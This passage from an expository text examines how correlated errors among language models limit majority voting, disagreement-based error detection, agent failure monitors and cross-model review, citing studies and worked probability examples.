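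Fortuna and Bertalanič saw the same effect when they scored 4,928 mixtures of their models. Nearly all the mixtures had less error than the average of their members' single-model teams, but only 4 per cent did better than the best of those teams. None did significantly better than a team of GPT-OSS-20B, the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five models, the error depended almost entirely on how accurate the members were and hardly at all on how correlated they were. When the five had similar accuracy, mixing them reduced the error by 6.6 per cent compared with their separate teams. This is about four times the median gain from using 30 copies of one model, but the mixtures did not clearly beat the best of the five.

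In the Colombian result, a majority of the 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time. Their average accuracy was 74.6 per cent, so if they had failed independently, a majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. Unequal accuracy cannot explain the shortfall by itself, and most of it must come from models failing together. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a vote could not identify that model.

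More elaborate voting rules did not solve this problem in Kohli's tests. One rule gave more weight to judges that had been accurate on other items, and another estimated each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes. On the main set, the actual vote was right 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Across four sets of tasks, the two rules closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the actual vote and the result expected from independent judges.

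#### The form of the answer

Voting works better when a question has many possible wrong answers. Suppose five models each have a 40 per cent chance of being right, independently of one another. If every wrong answer is the same, the right answer wins only when at least three models give it, which happens 32 per cent of the time. If the wrong answers are all different, two correct models are enough, and the right answer wins at least 66 per cent of the time.

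AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can easily differ. Liu's four models never all gave the same wrong answer on the 60 problems from the two years. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, all four gave the same wrong answer 14.3 per cent of the time. This helps explain why the mixed panel did so well on AIME 2024, while votes on questions with two, three or four options were often less accurate than the best model.

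The Amazon study seems to be an exception. Its 21 judges chose among three options and were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet no single judge scored higher than the vote of all 21. However, the scoring gave the vote an advantage. Each claim had a label from the program that generated it, and an expert reviewed that label only when the vote contradicted it. In the other 89 per cent of cases, the vote automatically counted as correct and any dissenting judge counted as wrong. An expert later checked 400 of these cases and overturned the label in 12, so the labels were mostly sound, but the comparison is still not neutral.

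### Shared difficulty and faulty answer keys

Models may make correlated errors simply because the same questions are hard for all of them, as with the programs in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Correlated errors therefore do not prove that the models have the same misconceptions.

Kohli tested this by using disagreement among the 100 human annotators as a measure of difficulty. Within each band of difficulty, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among the items, which kept the judge's error rate in that band but removed any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explained only about 15 per cent of the original correlation. The judges also failed together on easy items. Where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

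This rules out one kind of shared difficulty but not every kind. A sentence may be easy for people but hard for any system that learned language from text, and all the judges would then fail on it together. Whether to call the cause difficulty or a common blind spot is largely a choice of words and doesn't affect the accuracy of a vote.

Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the models. The estimate draws each person's label at random from the overall distribution of human answers, so it leaves out habits that some annotators share. Kohli also treated the human majority's answer as correct, which favours people over models.

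The way researchers define an error can also create a correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because the same outcome is subtracted from all three forecasts for an event, the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated.

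Suppose two forecasters know nothing and choose their probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04. The correlation between their errors is

- 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

This is higher than the figure for the three models, although these forecasters have only the events in common. Spiro compares 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but a fair comparison would need people's errors on the same questions, calculated in the same way. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common weakness.

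A wrong answer key can also make models appear to fail together, because models that all give the right answer are all marked wrong. To find such cases, Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged the 29 problems (of 529) on which the models agreed with each other but differed from the key by a factor of more than about 30. They could check four of the answers independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the other flagged problems were badly posed. Removing all 29 lowered the typical shared error by only 5.3 per cent, so wrong keys explain little of the correlation in that study.

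Marking errors may matter more where unanimous errors are rare. On six of the 198 GPQA questions, Liu's four models all gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct but in a format that the marking program did not accept. In a third case, the models gave an energy per mole and the key gave the same energy per gram. Liu counts this as a real error from a common convention, but someone who needed the number might consider the answer correct.

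Several of the hardest questions on Colombian law were faulty in a different way, because they referred to a government resolution missing from the prompt or to a court ruling issued after the models were trained. No choice of model would fix these shared errors, because they come from missing information rather than a flaw in the weights. Adding the missing document to the context could fix them for every copy at once.

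## Whether agreement and disagreement reveal failure

Disagreement among parallel copies can reveal a failure, as in the earlier example of the ordered triples, but only if the copies do not all make the same mistake. A single instance that answers only once cannot reveal a failure this way.

### Measuring disagreement by meaning

The best-known measure of disagreement is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to catch what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random draw. For example, when they asked a model what the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The method has three steps:

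1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy with the same formula as in the earlier count of ideas.

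If token probabilities are not available, using each group's share of the answers in place of its total probability works about as well. If ten copies name G12C in ten different sentences, the semantic entropy is 0. If six name G12C and four name G12D, it is 0.67. An entropy based on exact wording would be 2.3 in both cases, because no two sentences match.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 and the entropy of exact wording averaged 0.69.

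The grouping step can raise false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted this as disagreement. More seriously, as Farquhar and colleagues state, the method cannot catch an error the model makes every time, such as a misconception it learned in training.

### Errors that every copy repeats

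Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that semantic entropy misses. They sampled 15 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5, and added the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. If all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong, they called this a self-consistent error. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Disagreement between answers therefore reveals a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

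The table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers when Llama 3.1 8B answered the science questions. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the numbers a model computes as it processes an answer.

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
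| Model's own judgment of whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes on the same model and a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy performs so poorly on self-consistent errors largely because of how these errors are defined. They show almost no disagreement, so a detector based on disagreement can hardly rank them as more suspicious than correct answers. When copies vary a correct answer slightly, it can even seem more suspicious than the error. Detectors that do not rely on agreement also did worse on these errors, which is a more informative result.

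Agreement can mislead even when it is incomplete. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 answers per question. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often, and when it did, the answer was wrong in 36 per cent of cases. These models did not reason at length, and a few questions may have had faulty answer keys.

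Some of the agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35 per cent of 48 questions. Giving each copy the options in a different order would make this false agreement show up as disagreement.

Agreement between a model's work and its own later judgment has a similar weakness. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten frontier models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. Models that agreed with themselves more also tended to repeat more of the clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. This correlation does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a reason not to choose a model for consistency alone.

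### Asking a second model

The last row of the table shows that a second model can expose some errors the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues gave the second model the question and the first model's answer, then trained a probe on the second model's internal state. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on the first model alone scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion weights, smaller than Qwen, raised the score to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879.

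They tried this because self-consistent errors seldom recurred in another model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made a self-consistent one. This is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' finding that pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard, because their figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6 per cent also takes in questions that the second model got right.

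Both figures can be true at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 questions that model A gets wrong, and it gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked a given question. Model B is wrong on 40 of them and matches A's answer on 24, which is 60 per cent of their joint errors. If B repeats that answer on every sample for only ten of the 24, the overlap in self-consistent errors is 10 out of 100, or 10 per cent. The form of the questions also matters, because wrong answers to open questions can differ in more ways than wrong choices among three options.

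Ding's smaller comparison shows the same effect in real data. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 12 of the same questions in a set of 46 from GPQA, and chose the same wrong option on six. Those six are half of their joint errors but only about a quarter of all GPT-4.1's errors, because GPT-4.1 missed roughly half of the questions. Allowing for each model's preference for certain answer letters, chance would produce a match on 27 per cent of the joint errors. With only 12 questions, the excess could still be luck. The excess was clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with matches on ten of 14 joint errors (71 per cent) against 38 per cent expected.

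Someone using B to check A needs to know how many of A's errors B would fail to contradict. In the invented example, a single answer from B would expose 76 of the 100 errors but would not help recognise the other 24. The 9.6 per cent figure understates this remaining risk because it counts only errors that the second model also repeats on every sample.

Other methods need no examples marked right or wrong. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared the texts of five models of similar size. When one model's own samples agreed with each other, the other models disagreed with it more often if it was wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the tokens of the first model's answer.

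The second model has to differ in what it has learned. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared two copies of a small Qwen3 model with weights rounded to different numbers of digits. Disagreement between the copies detected errors with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of one copy's answer. Combining the two signals added only 0.009.

### How reasoning changes the signal

Models that reason before answering make fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers may be more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode.

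Althoubi measured a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a problem has n wrong answers and nₐ of them are answer a, then

- collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, suppose that six of eight answers are wrong, four of them say 147 and the other two each give a different number. The index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 40 per cent. Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons:

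| Problem set | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 30% | 49% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 10% | 19% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 16% | 59% |
| GPQA | 65% | 77% | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 59% | 77% |

The first three sets are competition mathematics with open answers, and the other two are multiple choice. The jump for the 32B model on AMC is based on very few problems. With reasoning on, a model makes repeated errors on fewer and possibly different problems, so Althoubi also ran the comparison on only the problems where the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

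Althoubi's result seems to disagree with Hägele and colleagues, who found that errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning. But they compared different questions, or longer and shorter runs, always with reasoning on, whereas Althoubi compared the same model with and without reasoning. A model could settle on one wrong answer more often when it reasons and still vary more on the problems that take it longest.

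Reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which voting could matter. The share of problems with fewer than half of the eight answers right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 per cent on average. On MATH-500, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over a single answer, with or without reasoning. A user of a reasoning model therefore encounters fewer failures, but disagreement among the answers is less likely to reveal each one.

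Weighting the votes by confidence did not help. Althoubi tried seven methods on eight models and five problem sets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5 per cent of the time. In the 8B model, a high probability for the final answer was a sign of correctness with reasoning off but of error with reasoning on. One possible reason is that the model's reasoning commits it to an answer before it writes that answer down.

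### What a unanimous vote is worth

People often use several models as judges and keep the decisions on which most of them agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five open-weight models, each with two prompts, choose the better of two responses to a request. The errors of these ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to only 3.51 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92 per cent on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

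Ignoring the correlation between votes on the same pair can change a conclusion. In repeated comparisons on 100 pairs of responses, a test that treated every vote as separate evidence found one side significantly better in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for a test that treated each pair as one piece of evidence.

The effective number of votes can be misleading. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the answer key for some pairs of responses, choosing pairs where judges biased towards a response's position would then be wrong. As the share of reversed pairs rose to 20 per cent, the correlation among votes fell and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so the judges looked more independent. Yet when at least three-quarters of them agreed, they were right only 79 per cent of the time.

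Bayes' rule gives the chance that one unanimous answer is right by comparing how often the copies would all agree on the right answer with how often they would all agree on a wrong one. The effective number does not give this chance because it is an average over many questions.

Suppose five copies answer a yes-or-no question. On ordinary questions, each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If every question is ordinary, all five are right with probability 0.8⁵, or 32.8 per cent, and all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent. A unanimous answer is therefore right 99.9 per cent of the time.

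Now suppose that on 5 per cent of questions a flaw in the weights makes every copy wrong. The user cannot tell which questions these are.

- All five right: 0.95 × 0.328 = 0.311
- All five wrong: 0.95 × 0.0003 + 0.05 = 0.050
- Chance that a unanimous answer is right: 0.311/(0.311 + 0.050) = 86%

| Copies, all agreeing | Chance of being right, no shared error | Chance of being right, shared error on 5% of questions |
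|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 89% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 67% |

Beyond three copies, each additional copy that agrees makes the answer less trustworthy. Among ten copies that are each right 80 per cent of the time, at least one would usually disagree, so complete agreement suggests that the question has triggered the flaw they share. If the copies were almost always right on ordinary questions, unanimity would be normal, and confidence would level off near 95 per cent instead of falling.

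The correlation between the copies' errors in this example is only 0.17, so the five copies count as three independent answerers. If three independent answerers, each right 76 per cent of the time, gave the same answer, they would be right 97 per cent of the time. Even the corrected count of three votes therefore overstates how reliable the copies' agreement is.

A sixth copy that agrees lowers the chance that the answer is right from 86 to 83 per cent. Suppose the sixth answer comes instead from a different model that is right 80 per cent of the time, including on the questions that trigger the first model's flaw. If it agrees, the chance rises to 96 per cent, or to 89 per cent if it shares the flaw on half of those questions.

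In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) applied the same reasoning to witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. They assumed that the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the line-up. They also assumed that a badly run line-up would lead 90 per cent of witnesses to pick the suspect, whether or not the suspect was guilty. If 1 per cent of line-ups are run that badly, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 per cent certainty. The paper also cites an ancient Jewish rule under which a court acquitted a defendant whom every judge voted to convict.

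### What the log of a long run shows

A long-running instance offers no vote, but its log can reveal a problem in other ways. *Sentry* (2026) uses a separate model to read an agent's recent steps and look for three kinds of failure:

- **Invalid actions**, which the environment cannot carry out.
- **Lack of progress**, such as repeating steps, stalling or stopping at the wrong time.
- **Faulty reasoning**, such as unsupported assumptions or drift away from the goal.

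A longer stretch of the log can also reveal contradictions, such as two different totals for the same set of customers. But a monitor that reads only recent steps will miss a contradiction with a much earlier step.

After a failure, the full log can help someone find where it began. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which nobody repaired before the run ended. Later steps that only act on the error or make it visible don't count. If one agent gives another a faulty instruction and the second carries it out, the instruction is the root cause. The final answers from parallel copies don't show the steps that led to them, so a user who wants to trace an error also needs each copy's log.

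Other failures leave a log that looks sound. The count in Serval's ledger was wrong, but it still rose by one at every step. An agent that misunderstands its task at the start can work consistently towards the wrong goal, and its log cannot show how another attempt would have handled the task. A second copy might expose the misunderstanding by reading the instructions differently, but not if the weights favour the mistaken reading.

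### Predicting failure partway through a run

Several groups have tried to detect a failing run early enough to stop or correct it. Researchers often report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 for such monitors, but *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of this performance can come from recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs.

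They give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A monitor that gives every run of the first task the same low risk score, and every run of the second the same high one, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Yet it can't distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task, so its AUROC within each task is 0.5.

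The difference was large in 80,036 runs of a coding agent based on Llama 3 models. A turn is one step by the agent.

| Predictor | AUROC, all runs together | AUROC, runs of the same task by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Past failure rate on the task, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Monitor after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Monitor after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The signal improved as the runs went on, but it was weaker for better models. The monitor did no better than chance on the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, even after 20 turns. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The failures of strong agents may look more like their successes.

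These scores are too low for stopping suspicious runs to help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with simulated monitors of different quality, under a fixed token budget. On one set of tasks, stopping suspicious runs increased the number of tasks solved only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Knowing which tasks were hard was more useful, because the budget could go to tasks the agent was likely to solve.

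Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Doomed from the Start*, where probes on an agent's internal state predicted failure from the first round of interaction. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested similar probes on coding tasks and found average within-task scores of only about 0.51. The studies used different tasks, but Ruan and colleagues' probes may have been detecting how hard each task was. Such probes could still save computing time by identifying tasks to abandon, but they would not help users decide whether to restart a run that has gone wrong.

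Waiting longer before stopping a run makes the signal more reliable but saves fewer tokens. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) builds on the observation that failed runs tend to be longer and more repetitive. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that their method ignores alarms during the first 20 steps and saves about 15 to 20 per cent of tokens. When it restarts, it keeps the agent's edits because they may be useful. A false alarm can still interrupt a run that would have succeeded.

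Repeating the whole task gives another sign of possible failure. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents were right 90.2 per cent of the time when their runs mostly used the same tools in the same order, and 61.2 per cent of the time when they did not. Differences in the details they passed to the tools were harmless. But task difficulty affects this comparison too, and hard tasks can also produce consistent failures. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models behaved consistently in 61 combinations of model and hard task, of which 52 were scored as wrong. In about 70 per cent of those 52, the agent confidently settled on a wrong answer.

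### Running enough copies to see a rare failure

Parallel copies can also reveal a failure that is unlikely to appear in a single run. As with coverage, if each copy independently fails with probability p, at least one of N copies fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Chance that one copy fails | At least one failure in 10 copies | At least one failure in 100 copies | Copies needed for a 95% chance |
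|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

When p is small, the last column is about 3/p. These numbers apply only if someone can recognise the failure when it occurs, for example because a program crashes or fails a reliable test.

If disagreement is the only sign, the copies must produce both right and wrong answers. With q as the chance that a copy is right, and with all wrong answers the same, the chance of seeing both is

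- 1 − qᴺ − (1 − q)ᴺ

Five copies disagree 94 per cent of the time if q is 50 per cent, 41 per cent if it is 90 per cent, and 5 per cent if it is 99 per cent. The formula also gives 41 per cent if q is 10 per cent and 5 per cent if q is 1 per cent, so the disagreement rate cannot show whether a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

An error that looks self-consistent in 15 samples may therefore not look so in a larger set. A model that is right 5 per cent of the time has a 46 per cent chance of giving 15 wrong answers in a row, but at least one of 100 answers will almost certainly be right. The user would still need a way to tell that the few differing answers are correct.

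The calculation does not hold when failures share a common cause. Suppose two models each fail on 1 per cent of all attempts. The first has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given task, while the second always fails on one task in 100 and never on the rest. If the user picks a task at random and runs 299 copies on it, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 95 per cent for the first model but 1 per cent for the second. When the second model fails, all 299 copies fail, so there is no disagreement to notice. If each copy instead received its own randomly chosen task, the chance of at least one failure would be 95 per cent for both models, though the user would need an outside check to recognise it.

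The common cause can also lie in the request. Suppose a model writes code to move a date forward by one year and never accounts for leap years. If every test starts from 5 June, a thousand copies of the program will pass. A single test that starts from 29 February would reveal the fault.

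## Using a fresh copy to review the work

Parallel copies can expose a mistake by disagreeing, but often there is only one piece of work to check, such as a program or a design. The user can ask the instance that did the work to review it, ask that instance a second time, ask a fresh copy in a new conversation, or ask a different model.

| Reviewer | Weights | Conversation that produced the work | Stated requirements |
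|---|---|---|---|
| The instance that did the work | Same | Has it | Has them |
| The same instance, asked again | Same | Has it, plus its first review | Has them |
| A fresh copy | Same | Does not have it | Only if the user supplies them |
| A different model | Different | Does not have it | Only if the user supplies them |

A fresh copy doesn't see the conversation that produced the work, which could help or harm its review. The conversation contains the author's reasons for thinking the work is right, which may lead a reviewer to accept a mistake. But it also contains what the user asked for and what was agreed, and without these a reviewer may not notice that something is missing.

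### Song's experiment and its correction

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested these options on 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model planted five errors in each, 150 in all. For example, a business-day calculator counted Saturdays, and a script credited Anthropic's MCP standard to OpenAI. Each kind of reviewer checked all 30 pieces three times.

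Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (P), the share of reported problems that match a planted error, with recall (R), the share of planted errors that the review found:

- F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A review that reports ten problems, including three of the five planted errors, has a precision of 30 per cent, a recall of 60 per cent and an F1 of 40 per cent. Real defects that nobody had planted counted as false alarms.

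| Reviewer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Fresh copy, work and original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Author's conversation, first review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| Author's conversation, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that a fresh copy given only the work beat all three alternatives. Its statistical tests used only the first run, and it wrongly stated that the ranking held in every run. When Song later reused the records, 92 per cent of the problem descriptions in the third run of first reviews in the author's conversation turned out to appear word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced the descriptions, so Song excluded that run.

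Excluding the doubtful run raised the average for a first review in the author's conversation from 24.5 to 27.1 per cent. This left the fresh copy with a lead of 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The lead across all three runs would have been significant, so the result depended on whether the doubtful run was included.

The fresh copy still did significantly better than a second review in the author's conversation, but that comparison also has problems. For the second review, the instance was prompted to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, so it may have left out errors from its first list, and Song scored only the second list. Together, the two reviews in the author's conversation found 53 of the 150 errors in the first run. Two fresh copies found 64, but other pairs of fresh reviews found as few as 45.

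The fresh copies may also have lost some credit because of language. Many of their reviews were in English, while the program that matched findings to errors compared keywords against an answer key in Korean.

### Adding a different model

In October, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gave the same 30 pieces to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, about 32 per cent, but its lead over a fresh copy of Claude was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0 per cent with the original request and 27.0 per cent without it, no better than Claude's first review of its own work.

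The differences were larger when Song combined two reviews and counted the errors that at least one of them found. In these comparisons, the fresh copies and GPT-5.4 received only the work.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Both in the author's conversation | 35.3% |
| Two fresh copies | 42.7% |
| One fresh copy and one by GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two fresh copies of Claude, a significant difference, but it did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. (The last row covers 29 of the 30 pieces because one GPT-5.4 session failed. On those 29, the gap was 4.1 points.) A single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 errors in the first run, as many as two fresh copies of Claude found together. The mixed pair's gain over two copies of Claude could mean that a different model notices different errors,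 but much of it may be because GPT-5.4 was better at this task.

The lists of errors give modest evidence that the models also found different errors. Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. The overlap averaged 52 per cent for two fresh copies of Claude and 46 per cent for a fresh copy paired with GPT-5.4. It was 60 per cent for a fresh copy paired with a review in the author's conversation, no lower than for two fresh copies, so removing the conversation did not noticeably change which errors Claude found.

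The two models still missed the same errors more often than expected by chance. In the first run, the fresh copy found 37.3 per cent of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 42.7 per cent. Together they found 56.7 per cent, but would have found 64 per cent if each had found errors independently of the other.

Song does not separate a reviewer's independence from its skill, because the work reviewed had one author and the strongest reviewer was also a different model. A test that did so would need work by more than one author and a different model that was equally good at finding the errors.

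The records are also weak, because the reviews by Claude survive only as structured files, without the raw output. Nobody checked the matching program by hand, and it could give credit to a review that pointed to the right line without describing the error. The headline figure uses the first run, in which the fresh copy found 56 errors; it found 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 per cent of the errors, and pairs of fresh copies found 30.0 to 42.7 per cent.

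Song repeated the two-review comparison on published data from another benchmark and found that mixing helped by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of nearly two points. Those data came from older models and measured something slightly different.

Whether a different model reviews better than Claude may depend on the type of work. On documents, all six arrangements with a different model had a higher F1 than all four with Claude. On code, the fresh copy of Claude scored highest, at 40.7 per cent, compared with 29.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. Song did not test these differences for significance. A different model can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge. In 136 cases, the other models appeared to report that a real feature or tool from Claude's side did not exist.

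### When the different model is weaker

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all four pairings of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as author and reviewer on 116 medium and hard programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft in a separate call. It could not run the code and had to return a final program, which hidden tests scored.

| Author | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Final programs that passed | Repaired | Broken |
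|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The different model helped when it was the stronger of the two and did harm when it was the weaker. GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's ten failed drafts, as many as a fresh copy of Claude did. Being a different model may have helped it, but three repairs are too few to tell. GPT-5.5 did most of its harm by breaking 13 of the 106 drafts that already worked. In one case, it replaced a sound method with a new one that failed. Asking the reviewer for a list of problems instead of a finished program might have avoided some of this harm, because the reviewer would not have had to rewrite anything.

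The fresh copy of GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of the 33 failures among its own model's drafts. Some of those repairs may have come from having another try, which the study can't rule out because it did not have GPT-5.5 write a second program without seeing the first. Claude had less to gain from a review. It spent more than twice as long on each draft, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that it had already caught most of what a reviewer could find.

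Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, covered many more pairs, using 37 open-weight models and nine sets of problems. One model solved a problem, and another, or the same one in a separate call, judged whether the answer was right. Their main measure is the verifier gain:

- verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

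Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a checker accepts 54 of those along with 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 82 per cent are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the checker instead accepts 36 of the wrong answers, only 60 per cent of the accepted answers are right, which is no gain, although the checker still accepts nine in ten of the right answers.

The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another model family. The more closely two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. The reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek already questioned or checked their work in 96 and 73 per cent of their solutions respectively, which left fewer errors for a separate check to catch. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 questioned or checked theirs in only 1 to 2 per cent.

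These results are better evidence for independence than Song's because they cover so many pairs. But skill could also play a role, because when a strong model checks answers from other families, many of them come from weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot.

### What a fresh reviewer cannot see

In Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model, one long-running instance, the elephant, works out a software design with a person. Fresh instances, the goldfish, then read the design without seeing that conversation. If a goldfish cannot explain what to build, a new programmer probably could not either.

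Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested what such a reader misses. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents and paired each document with a scripted conversation about how the design came about. Fresh copies of Claude Opus reviewed every document three times with the conversation and three times without it.

| Planted defect | Found with the document only | Found with the conversation too |
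|---|---|---|
| The document leaves out an agreed decision | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| The document conflicts with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| The document is visibly wrong, contradictory or incomplete | 88.4% | 87.5% |

One developer asked for commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design allowed five minutes. A reviewer who sees only the design can understand it perfectly and still approve it. The 0.2 per cent is largely a result of how the test was made, because Farrag discarded any conflict that test reviewers could spot from the document alone. The first row is more informative, because the missing decisions sometimes left clues. For example, one design required a log of events but left out the decision to turn off writing to disk during tests, and a careful reader might ask about that.

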